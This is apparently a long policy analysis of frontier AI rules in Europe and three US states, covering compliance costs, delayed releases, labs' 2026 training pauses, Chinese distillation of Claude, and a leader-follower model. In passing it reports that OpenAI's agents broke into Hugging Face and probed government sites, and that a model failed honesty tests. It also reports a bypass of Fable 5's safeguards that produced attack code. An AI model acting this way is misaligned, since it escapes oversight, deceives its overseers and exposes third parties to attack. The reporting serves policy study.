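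Collecting a fine would be harder. A Chinese developer that wants European or American business customers has a reason to comply, since it could lose contracts or assets. A developer that only publishes weights has less to lose. If the Commission ordered it to withdraw a model, European companies might stop offering the model, but people could keep copies they had already downloaded.

The American laws mostly do not cover governments. New York and Illinois define the "persons" they regulate as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a foreign ministry that trained its own model would have no duties under them. Koonin is right that frontier rules do little to restrain authoritarian states' research programmes. The three state laws are not designed to do so, but they do cover companies in those countries that serve American customers with large enough models.

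### Do the rules require misuse monitoring?

None of the state laws requires a developer to watch its customers. A large developer's framework must describe how it reduces catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the methods. If it lists API monitoring, it must carry it out or risk a fine. In Illinois, the auditor will also have to assess the developer's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this requirement with laws that rely on developers' own documents and reports.

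The same provision gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A lab that promises to run two classifiers on every exchange is far easier to catch in a violation than one that promises "appropriate safeguards".

The laws also cover only a small part of the misuse that monitoring finds. All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping control. The propaganda networks, fake dating profiles and surveillance tools in Anthropic's reports fall far short of this definition. Even a hugely destructive version of the 2025 espionage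 campaign might not qualify, because people directed it.

The states set a demanding standard for the dangers they do cover. A developer can ignore the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form only if it comes from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer above the threshold therefore could not exclude a risk from its SB 53 assessment by comparing its model with other open models, a comparison OpenAI made for gpt-oss-120b.

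Europe's code comes closest to rewarding monitoring. Its examples of suitable safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, limiting API access to vetted users, and initially withholding the weights. A signatory can use other methods, but a company that hosts its model has more of these options than one that publishes the weights. The White House accord is mainly about monitoring the models themselves. Its signatories promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and to prevent them from hacking other systems in unintended ways. That promise addresses incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

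The federal order is the only one of these measures with a provision aimed at malicious users. It instructs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not mention monitoring customers.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment would regulate the developer as an entity, for instance once its yearly spending on AI research and development passes a certain amount. They think compute thresholds are the wrong way to decide whom to regulate. Under their approach, the developer's duties would cover its activities as a whole, including how it uses unreleased models and protects its research.

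One reason for the change is that training computation has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Developers can improve a model by giving it more time to work on each answer or by training it on another model's outputs. Another reason is that some dangers arise inside the company before it releases anything. The state laws already partly take this approach, with a revenue threshold and required reports on internal use, but their first test is still whether the company has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

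The table compares five invented developers, all of which offer their models in Europe and the United States. The last column assumes a threshold of $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue | AI research spending | EU AI Act | State laws | Spending threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Established frontier lab | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
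| Rich start-up with no sales | 2 × 10^26 | 0 | $1.5 billion | Covered | Light duties, no fines | Covered |
| Technology giant with an efficient model | 8 × 10^24 | $50 billion | $5 billion | Only if designated | Not covered | Covered |
| Lean open-weight developer | 3 × 10^25 | $200 million | $300 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hobbyist retraining a downloaded model | 10^19 | 0 | $500 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

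The spending threshold closes two gaps in the state laws. It fully covers the start-up, which could cause a serious accident without selling anything, and the technology giant, whose model may be far more capable than its training computation suggests. But it would not cover the lean developer, whose model attackers may find the most useful because they can run it in private. Carnegie's approach is therefore better suited to preventing accidents and recklessness at rich companies than to controlling what malicious users can download. A legislature could lower the threshold to include the lean developer, but it would also regulate many companies whose models pose little danger.

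### Are the regulated companies the responsible ones?

The companies with the heaviest legal duties are largely the ones people mean by "responsible labs". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train very large models, earn far more than $500 million a year and publish safety frameworks. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers already had such frameworks, but complained that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

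The laws cover companies based on size, however, and a large company can be careless. A developer that exceeds the thresholds but has weak safeguards must still publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The laws change little for a developer that already had a good framework, apart from adding paperwork and the threat of a fine, but a developer without one has to create it. Among the companies the laws cover, then, the least careful should have to change the most, provided the regulator doesn't accept vague frameworks.

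The objection to frontier rules is stronger for developers outside the thresholds. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 has weak safeguards, may well have no duties under the state laws. California's lawmakers exempted smaller companies to avoid burdening developers behind the frontier. They also conceded in the findings that these companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. They wrote that in 2025, and open models have since moved closer to the frontier at hacking.

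## How much do rules slow the labs they bind?

A rule on frontier AI can take up a lab's staff time, delay a release, limit training, or leave the lab unsure what the law allows. These affect research in very different ways, though opponents tend to group them together as "burden".

Paperwork mostly costs labs money. A lab can hire lawyers and writers to produce a safety framework, and this slows research only if it also occupies engineers who would otherwise be testing or building models. A delay before release costs the lab sales, but its researchers can keep using the finished model and start training the next one. A limit on training slows research directly, but the current laws don't impose one. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out the pre-training safety procedures in SB 1047, a failed 2024 California bill.

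Legal uncertainty can delay work at any stage, because a lawyer who can't tell whether the law covers a project may advise putting it off. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. If so, the uncertainty affects research as well as sales. The EU's AI Office may reduce this uncertainty by talking to companies early. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

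### What compliance costs

The US Commerce Department estimated that a reporting rule it proposed under President Biden would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Developers of advanced models would have had to report to the department every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If the rule had covered only five companies, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

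Industry groups told the department that its figure was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that compliance would cost a business between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work as a compliance officer would. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart takes his chatbot experiments as a sign that official figures are too low, but for this rule ChatGPT's estimate is below the official figure, and Claude's is about four times ChatGPT's. He does warn that all such estimates are unreliable, including the government's.

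Rinehart's article also contains cost estimates in the billions of dollars for California privacy rules. Those rules could cover as many as 52,326 businesses, so the estimates are of little use for estimating the cost of laws that bind a handful of AI developers. For SB 53, the California Legislature's fiscal analysis estimates the state's own costs, such as those of enforcing whistleblower protections.

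None of these figures measures what a lab spends to comply with the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which all require more than a quarterly report. The table therefore compares the price of a single training run with two yearly costs: the payments executive's upper figure and an invented $5 million, which leaves room for testing and audits. The training costs use the same assumed chip prices as the earlier estimate for GLM-4.7.

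| Training run | Computing cost | $815,500 as a share | $5 million as a share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large frontier run (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | $700 million | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| At the state laws' threshold (10^26) | $140 million | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| At the EU's threshold (10^25) | $14 million | 6% | 36% |

Even the higher figure is small for a leading lab. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier draft of the bill, estimates that a training run at California's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If the run cost $80 million, the two shares would be 1 and 6 per cent. The post says early-stage start-ups already cannot afford such a run.

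A fixed cost is fifty times as heavy a burden for a developer at the EU's threshold as for the large frontier lab. California's revenue threshold reduces this problem, but the EU's main duties have no such exemption. A small company might respond by training just below the EU's threshold or by staying out of Europe.

A large company can also absorb the staff time more easily. Claude's 1,140 hours are about two-thirds of one employee's working year, or roughly 2 per cent of the labour in a company of 30 people and 0.02 per cent in a company of 3,000. The work could still be a burden if it fell on the few people who can test a model for dangerous abilities. But labs choose to divert much more staff time than this. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from several teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

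### The dispute over New York's law

In June 2025, when New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act but the governor had not signed it, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued against it in Lawfare. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) lists his four main objections. The fines might be too small to deter large companies and too large for small ones. The state's attorney general had limited resources and might use them badly. Terms such as "appropriate" safeguards and "unreasonable" risk were ambiguous. There might not be enough independent auditors to do the checks the bill required. Two other critics, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, had made similar points about SB 1047, and added that compliance might burden small open-source developers more than the big closed labs.

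Salib, who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, mostly accepts these criticisms but thinks they would count against any law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited resources. He also considers the bill unusually light, because it covered only developers that spent at least $100 million on training and let them choose their own precautions. He thinks a company with that budget could probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it.

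The act has since become lighter still, with smaller fines and a revenue threshold for the heavier duties. Whether there are enough auditors now matters mainly in Illinois. Salib conceded that a second, third or fourth state law might create a patchwork of conflicting rules, though one could not. Three states now have such laws. He expected states to copy one another, and New York did align its act with California's, which Morrison Foerster thinks could make it easier for large developers to comply in both. But Illinois then added an audit requirement, so the critics' worry about diverging rules had some basis.

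Supporters also reply that the duties resemble what labs already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state laws, the EU's code of practice and the voluntary safety commitments companies made in Seoul, and finds that their approaches converge. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted partners, and European guidance on systemic risk suggests that kind of staged access, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

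Complying still adds work for a lab that already tests its models, because it has to document the tests well enough to satisfy a regulator. The lab also loses the option of skipping a promised test when a rival is about to launch. Opponents can fairly count that as a delay, although supporters want the law because it removes that option.

### Models that reached Europe late

Companies can release a model in the United States and hold it back in Europe, so comparing release dates gives some evidence of regulation's effect. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation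 and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than text models. The GovAI report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone, so we can't infer much from this finding about the Act's effects now that the Commission can impose fines.

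Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. Even before 2026, Europeans seldom had to wait for the best model. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app arrived in the EU 71 days late while it was the top-ranked model, although European developers could use it through the API from the same day as Americans.

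The companies' explanations for delays may be self-serving. According to CEPA, another think tank, many European policymakers believe that American companies hold products back to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta kept the multimodal version of its Llama model out of the EU but released it in the UK, which has similar data protection laws. Meta may have been applying political pressure, but its decision also fits GovAI's explanation that EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify them.

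People sometimes blame frontier rules for delays that have other causes. Apple left iPhones and iPads in the EU out of the launch of its Siri AI assistant because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026). A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, replied that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards. Ogouchi's *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent was still limited to the United States and Canada in October. That excluded many countries with no frontier law, as well as Europe.

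A late European release also does little to slow research, because the lab has already trained the model and is selling it elsewhere. The delay mainly harms European users, including any who wanted the model for defence.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US export controls on Fable 5 had a much wider effect than a late European release, because they took the model off the market everywhere. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order received on the evening of 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and general access returned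 the next day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, so this account comes mainly from Anthropic, which thought the order was unjustified. Bove reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the controls had been relaxed and said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

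Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the same demonstration, and all of them could, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, the suspension comes close to what opponents of regulation describe. Customers lost a closely monitored model for about 18 days, while an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Research may have suffered too, because the order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. The models have returned, but the classifier that Anthropic added flags harmless coding requests more often.

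Still, the episode is poor evidence against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither gives the state that power. Anthropic concludes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. A lab that expects governments to intervene anyway may prefer a predictable law to a sudden order. Such interventions may be spreading, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The GovAI report suggests that American national security concerns may now restrict Europe's access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

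### When labs paused by themselves

Labs' voluntary actions in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of a legal limit on training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced in August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks. The pause covered models intended for deployment, according to Standart's Bulgarian news report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. The break-in delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra by several weeks while OpenAI rebuilt its safety tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

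Competitors kept releasing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were out by the time Astra appeared in early September. OpenAI could still claim that Astra beat both American rivals on a range of tests, though not all. The delay did not visibly erase OpenAI's lead. If open models trail by four to seven months at hacking, a complete two-week stop would shrink that gap by about a tenth, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training.

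Anthropic's pause was also partial. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 around the same time, which suggests that the pause did little to delay its products.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In late September it paused training of its latest models for no fixed period, saying it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within days OpenAI had also called off the model's October release because it had failed safety and alignment tests, including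 tests of honesty. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by 21 October Meta had launched the proprietary Muse Wonder and then Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model for programming and agents. Meta had probably done most of the training before OpenAI paused, so these launches don't show that it took advantage of the pause.

A voluntary pause is weak evidence of how much a law would slow a lab. The company chooses when to stop and which work to exempt, and it can start again if the pause sets it back too far. A legal pause might last much longer and interrupt a lab's most important training run. In that respect, the 2026 pauses probably understate how much a law would slow a lab. But OpenAI stopped alone, and a law would also stop its competitors in the same country, so OpenAI would risk losing less ground to them.

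The pauses also affect how to count *L*, the number of months by which a rule delays the labs, because some of that delay would have happened without the rule. For example, a law forbidding OpenAI to release a model that failed the company's own safety tests would not have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra any further, because OpenAI had already cancelled the launch.

### Do large labs want the rules?

Some critics think regulation burdens the large labs too little. They suspect these companies of supporting rules that would hurt their competitors, especially the makers of cheap open models. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that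 American labs are calling for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models undercut their prices. Both think the labs have genuine safety concerns but also commercial motives.

The cartel charge is strongest when labs ask for permission to coordinate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and an antitrust exemption that would let labs coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Companies allowed to agree on how fast to develop models could also use the agreement to protect their profits. An exemption would need limits on what they could discuss and someone outside the industry to enforce those limits.

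Laws like California's are a poor way to protect large companies, because those companies bear the heaviest duties. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU's lower threshold is more likely to help incumbents, since the same fixed costs take a larger share of a small rival's budget. Anthropic wants strong rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", but it could afford the same duties more easily than a company with a tenth of its revenue could.

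If compliance costs led open-weight developers to publish fewer models, criminals would have fewer new ones to choose from, though they could keep their existing copies. To the extent that a rule protects incumbents by suppressing open models, it therefore slows malicious actors too, but it also deprives legitimate users of those models.

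## If the leading labs slow down, do the others slow down too?

A law that binds only the leading American labs can still slow other developers if they make part of their progress by copying the leaders. Criminals who download open-weight models would then wait longer for better ones. But if the other developers can advance just as fast without copying, the law slows only the labs it binds.

### What a follower gets from a leader

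The most direct way for a lab to learn from a leader is distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Labs do this legitimately with their own models, to make a small one that performs nearly as well as a large one. The most useful answers include the model's reasoning, because the follower can then train its model on the steps as well as the conclusion.

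A follower can also use the leader's model to help with its own research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement-learning environments and advance its research on model architecture. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to grade its models' answers and filter its training data.

Labs that are behind can use published methods without repeating the failed experiments that led to them. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, studied the speed of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic blacked out much of the report before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

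Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including knowledge of what didn't work. Even a trailing lab that learns nothing about a leader's methods can still see what is possible. For example, once a rival's model can find serious software flaws by itself, spending a year's computing budget on that ability looks much less risky.

If the leading lab stopped work tomorrow, its followers would still have the papers, their engineers and any answers they had already collected from its models. They would run short only of new material, so the leader's slowdown would take time to affect them.

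### The distillation campaigns

American labs have complained about distillation since January 2025, when OpenAI said DeepSeek might have used its data without permission (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports a June letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

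By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

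Anthropic observed the companies over different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare than totals. For periods given as a range of months, the averages are calculated as if the observations covered every day of those months.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
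| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek had a twelfth as many exchanges with Claude as Alibaba in total, but about half as many per day. These numbers don't measure how much each company learned, because some of the exchanges had other uses. For example, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model.

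One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, and Anthropic could see the request. A user who picks a Chinese model to avoid American monitoring can therefore be using a monitored American service without knowing it.

China's Commerce Ministry says the charge of industrial-scale distillation has "no factual or legal basis", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours. Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who calls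 distillation a common industry technique and the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

Tian is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the specific allegations about fake accounts. Three American agencies support Anthropic on the main point. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six Chinese developers, five of which Anthropic also accuses. The agencies may have relied partly on the labs' own data, so their support is not fully independent.

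### How much does distillation help?

The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They also dispute DeepSeek's claim that it trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

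A good test of distillation would train two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, one with the distilled answers and one without. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and logical reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Distillation does not transfer the original model's safeguards. But Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the effect, so nobody can use its findings to estimate how many months distillation saves.

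Anthropic sells the product it accuses others of copying and has asked Congress to penalise the Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The followers' behaviour is better evidence that distillation is valuable, because companies don't maintain thousands of fake accounts to collect worthless data. This behaviour shows that copying is cheaper than the alternatives, but not how far the companies would have got without copying.

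Z.ai's GLM-5.3 illustrates the difficulty. The company credits the model's gains to further training alone. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers used public data on software flaws to write hacking challenges before the release, and collected solutions from another American lab's top model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. So at least part of the improvement may have come from American models. But Z.ai wrote the challenges itself, and might have achieved much of the same gain by letting its own model practise on them.

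### A model of leaders and followers

A simple model can show what different degrees of dependence would mean. It is an illustration with chosen numbers and does not forecast anything. The leader gains *g* points a year on an index of capability, and the followers normally advance at the same pace, *G* points behind. A rule cuts the leader's pace by a fraction *r* for *T* years. The followers' dependence, *s*, is the share of the leader's slowdown that reaches them, from 0 to 1. (The letters *g* and *s* stood for amounts of harm in the earlier formula. Here they have nothing to do with harm.)

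Gap after *T* years = *G* − *r* × *g* × *T* × (1 − *s*)

Points the followers lose = *s* × *r* × *g* × *T*

Suppose *g* is 15 points a year, roughly the recent gain on Epoch AI's index, and *G* is 5 points, or four months of progress at that pace. If a rule slows the leader by a fifth for one year, the leader loses 3 points, or 2.4 months of progress.

| Dependence (*s*) | Leader loses | Followers lose | Gap after one year |
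|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3 points | 0 points | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 3 points | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 3 points | 3 points | 5 points |

The rule slows the leader more than the followers whenever *s* is below 1, so opponents of regulation are right about relative delay unless *s* equals 1. Malicious actors who rely on the followers' models also lose capability whenever *s* is above 0, but they lose only future improvements, so a fraudster who is satisfied with a model downloaded last year loses nothing at any value of *s*.

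Even a moderate delay to malicious actors can change whether a rule does net harm. In the earlier example of a harmful rule, the labs lost two months, malicious actors lost no time, and the net harm was 5 units. With *s* at 0.5, attackers who depend on the followers would lose one month. If each month of delay to them prevents 6 units of harm (another invented figure), the net harm falls from 5 to −1, so the rule makes the world slightly safer.

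In the model, if the followers are fully independent, a 20 per cent slowdown by the leading labs uses up their 5-point lead in 20 months, and a complete pause uses it up in four. With *s* at 0.5, the lead lasts 40 months and eight months respectively. Anyone planning a "surgical pause", in which the leading labs spend their lead on safety research, would need to know which value of *s* to use.

The assumption that *s* stays constant is probably wrong, because a follower can keep copying what the leader has already released. Suppose a follower gains 5 points a year from its own work and copies at a yearly rate of twice its gap to the leader, so a 5-point gap adds 10 points a year. If the leader slows from 15 points a year to 12, the gap shrinks, leaving less to copy. After three months, the follower has lost 21 per cent as much progress as the leader, rising to 57 per cent after one year and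 75 per cent after two. With these numbers, a slowdown mainly narrows the lead at first, then holds the follower back more the longer it lasts.

### How dependent are the followers?

Nobody has measured *s*. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says closed models have kept a six-month lead for several years. We would expect a steady lag if followers advance by copying, but labs that read the same papers and invest at similar rates could also keep a constant gap without any distillation.

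China's chip shortage is a stronger reason to think that *s* is well above zero. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes China's reliance on distillation to its limited computing power, which he puts at about a tenth of America's (Business Standard, *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China*, 2026). He compares China to a water skier behind an American speedboat. When the boat slows down, so does the skier. The shortage also limits how much a Chinese lab could speed up its own research to make up for getting less help from American models.

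The comparison to a skier exaggerates how much the followers depend on the leaders, however. Chinese developers train their own base models, and without them they could not make much use of distilled answers. When the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Beijing insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Given the scale of the alleged campaigns, it is hard to believe that all of this progress was independent, but a good part of it probably was.

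So *s* is very likely above 0, and a value of 1 would require followers to make no use of their own ideas when the leaders slow down. The evidence on where it falls between 0 and 1 is poor. It probably also varies by ability. A follower can easily copy skills that show up in written answers, such as coding, but gets less from a leader's model when the skill depends on long practice with the follower's own training systems.

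A sudden change in the leaders' speed would help measure *s*. If the leaders doubled their pace and the followers soon did too, that would suggest the followers depend heavily on them. If the gap grew instead, much of the leaders' progress must have been hard to copy. A similar test may have begun inside Anthropic.

### The models that followers can't see

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the benchmark result as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration,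 and attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released, including three that finished training between July and October. An earlier calculation by Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes those new models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

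People have taken this to mean that unreleased models are pulling further ahead of open ones. That is plausible, but it is an inference, because METR studied only Anthropic. In the model, if the leader's pace rose from 15 points a year to 28.5 while the followers kept their old pace, a 5-point gap would grow to 18.5 points in a year. If half the acceleration reached the followers, the gap would grow to about 12 points. Comparing open models with public closed ones can't reveal such a gap until Anthropic releases the new models.

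The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. The benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in less tidy work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify the result. METR's researchers disagreed somewhat about it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times.

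If the internal lead really is growing, there is less reason to fear that a modest rule would let someone else take the lead. A lab that is 12 points ahead can lose 3 and still be much further ahead than it was a year earlier. But followers can't distil a model they can't access, so slowing a lab's secret research would do little to slow them until the date when the lab would otherwise have released the results.

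### Delaying release or limiting training

Followers can distil only the models they can access, so a rule that delays release affects them differently from a rule that limits training. Suppose a law makes labs wait an extra two months before selling access to a finished model, but lets them keep training. If models improve by 15 points a year, the best public model is then 2.5 points weaker than it would have been, while the leader's internal research continues at full speed. With *s* at 0.5, followers who learn from public models lose 1.25 points, and the gap between them and the leader's best internal model grows from 5 points to 6.25. With the same dependence, a 20 per cent cut in training for a year would instead shrink the gap from 5 points to 3.5.

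The delay rule therefore slows the followers more than it slows the lab's own research, but it sets them back only once. If every model comes out two months late, public models stay two months behind schedule but improve as quickly as before. The value of 0.5 may also be too high in this case, because followers can still hire the leader's staff and read its papers.

Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Restricting how a public model answers can also work. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, and gave up when the safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another lab's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A delay that applied to only one lab could fail in the same way, since followers would distil a competitor's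 model instead.

A release delay makes customers and defenders wait, and it leaves the lab running an increasingly powerful system that few outsiders can examine. It also does nothing to prevent accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Labs are also trying to make their public models harder to copy. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to belong to resellers. The American agencies recommend that providers secretly give less useful answers to users they suspect of distillation. If these defences work, the followers will slow down even without frontier regulation. They will also depend less on the leading labs, so a later slowdown by those labs would affect them less.

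### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

In the best-known version of the argument about followers, President Trump holds that strong regulation would slow American companies and let China take the lead. On 21 September 2026 he wrote on social media, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and named China as the main threat to an American victory. At the United Nations he then rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

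The argument is strong when the danger comes from a rival state. In the model, the American lead shrinks whenever *s* is below 1, and with no dependence at all it falls from 5 points to 2 in one year. A government that expects a military contest may care more about the size of that lead than about how capable either side's models are. China also generates more electricity than the United States, and AI needs growing amounts of it, so China might be able to use an American pause to build data centres if it could get the chips.

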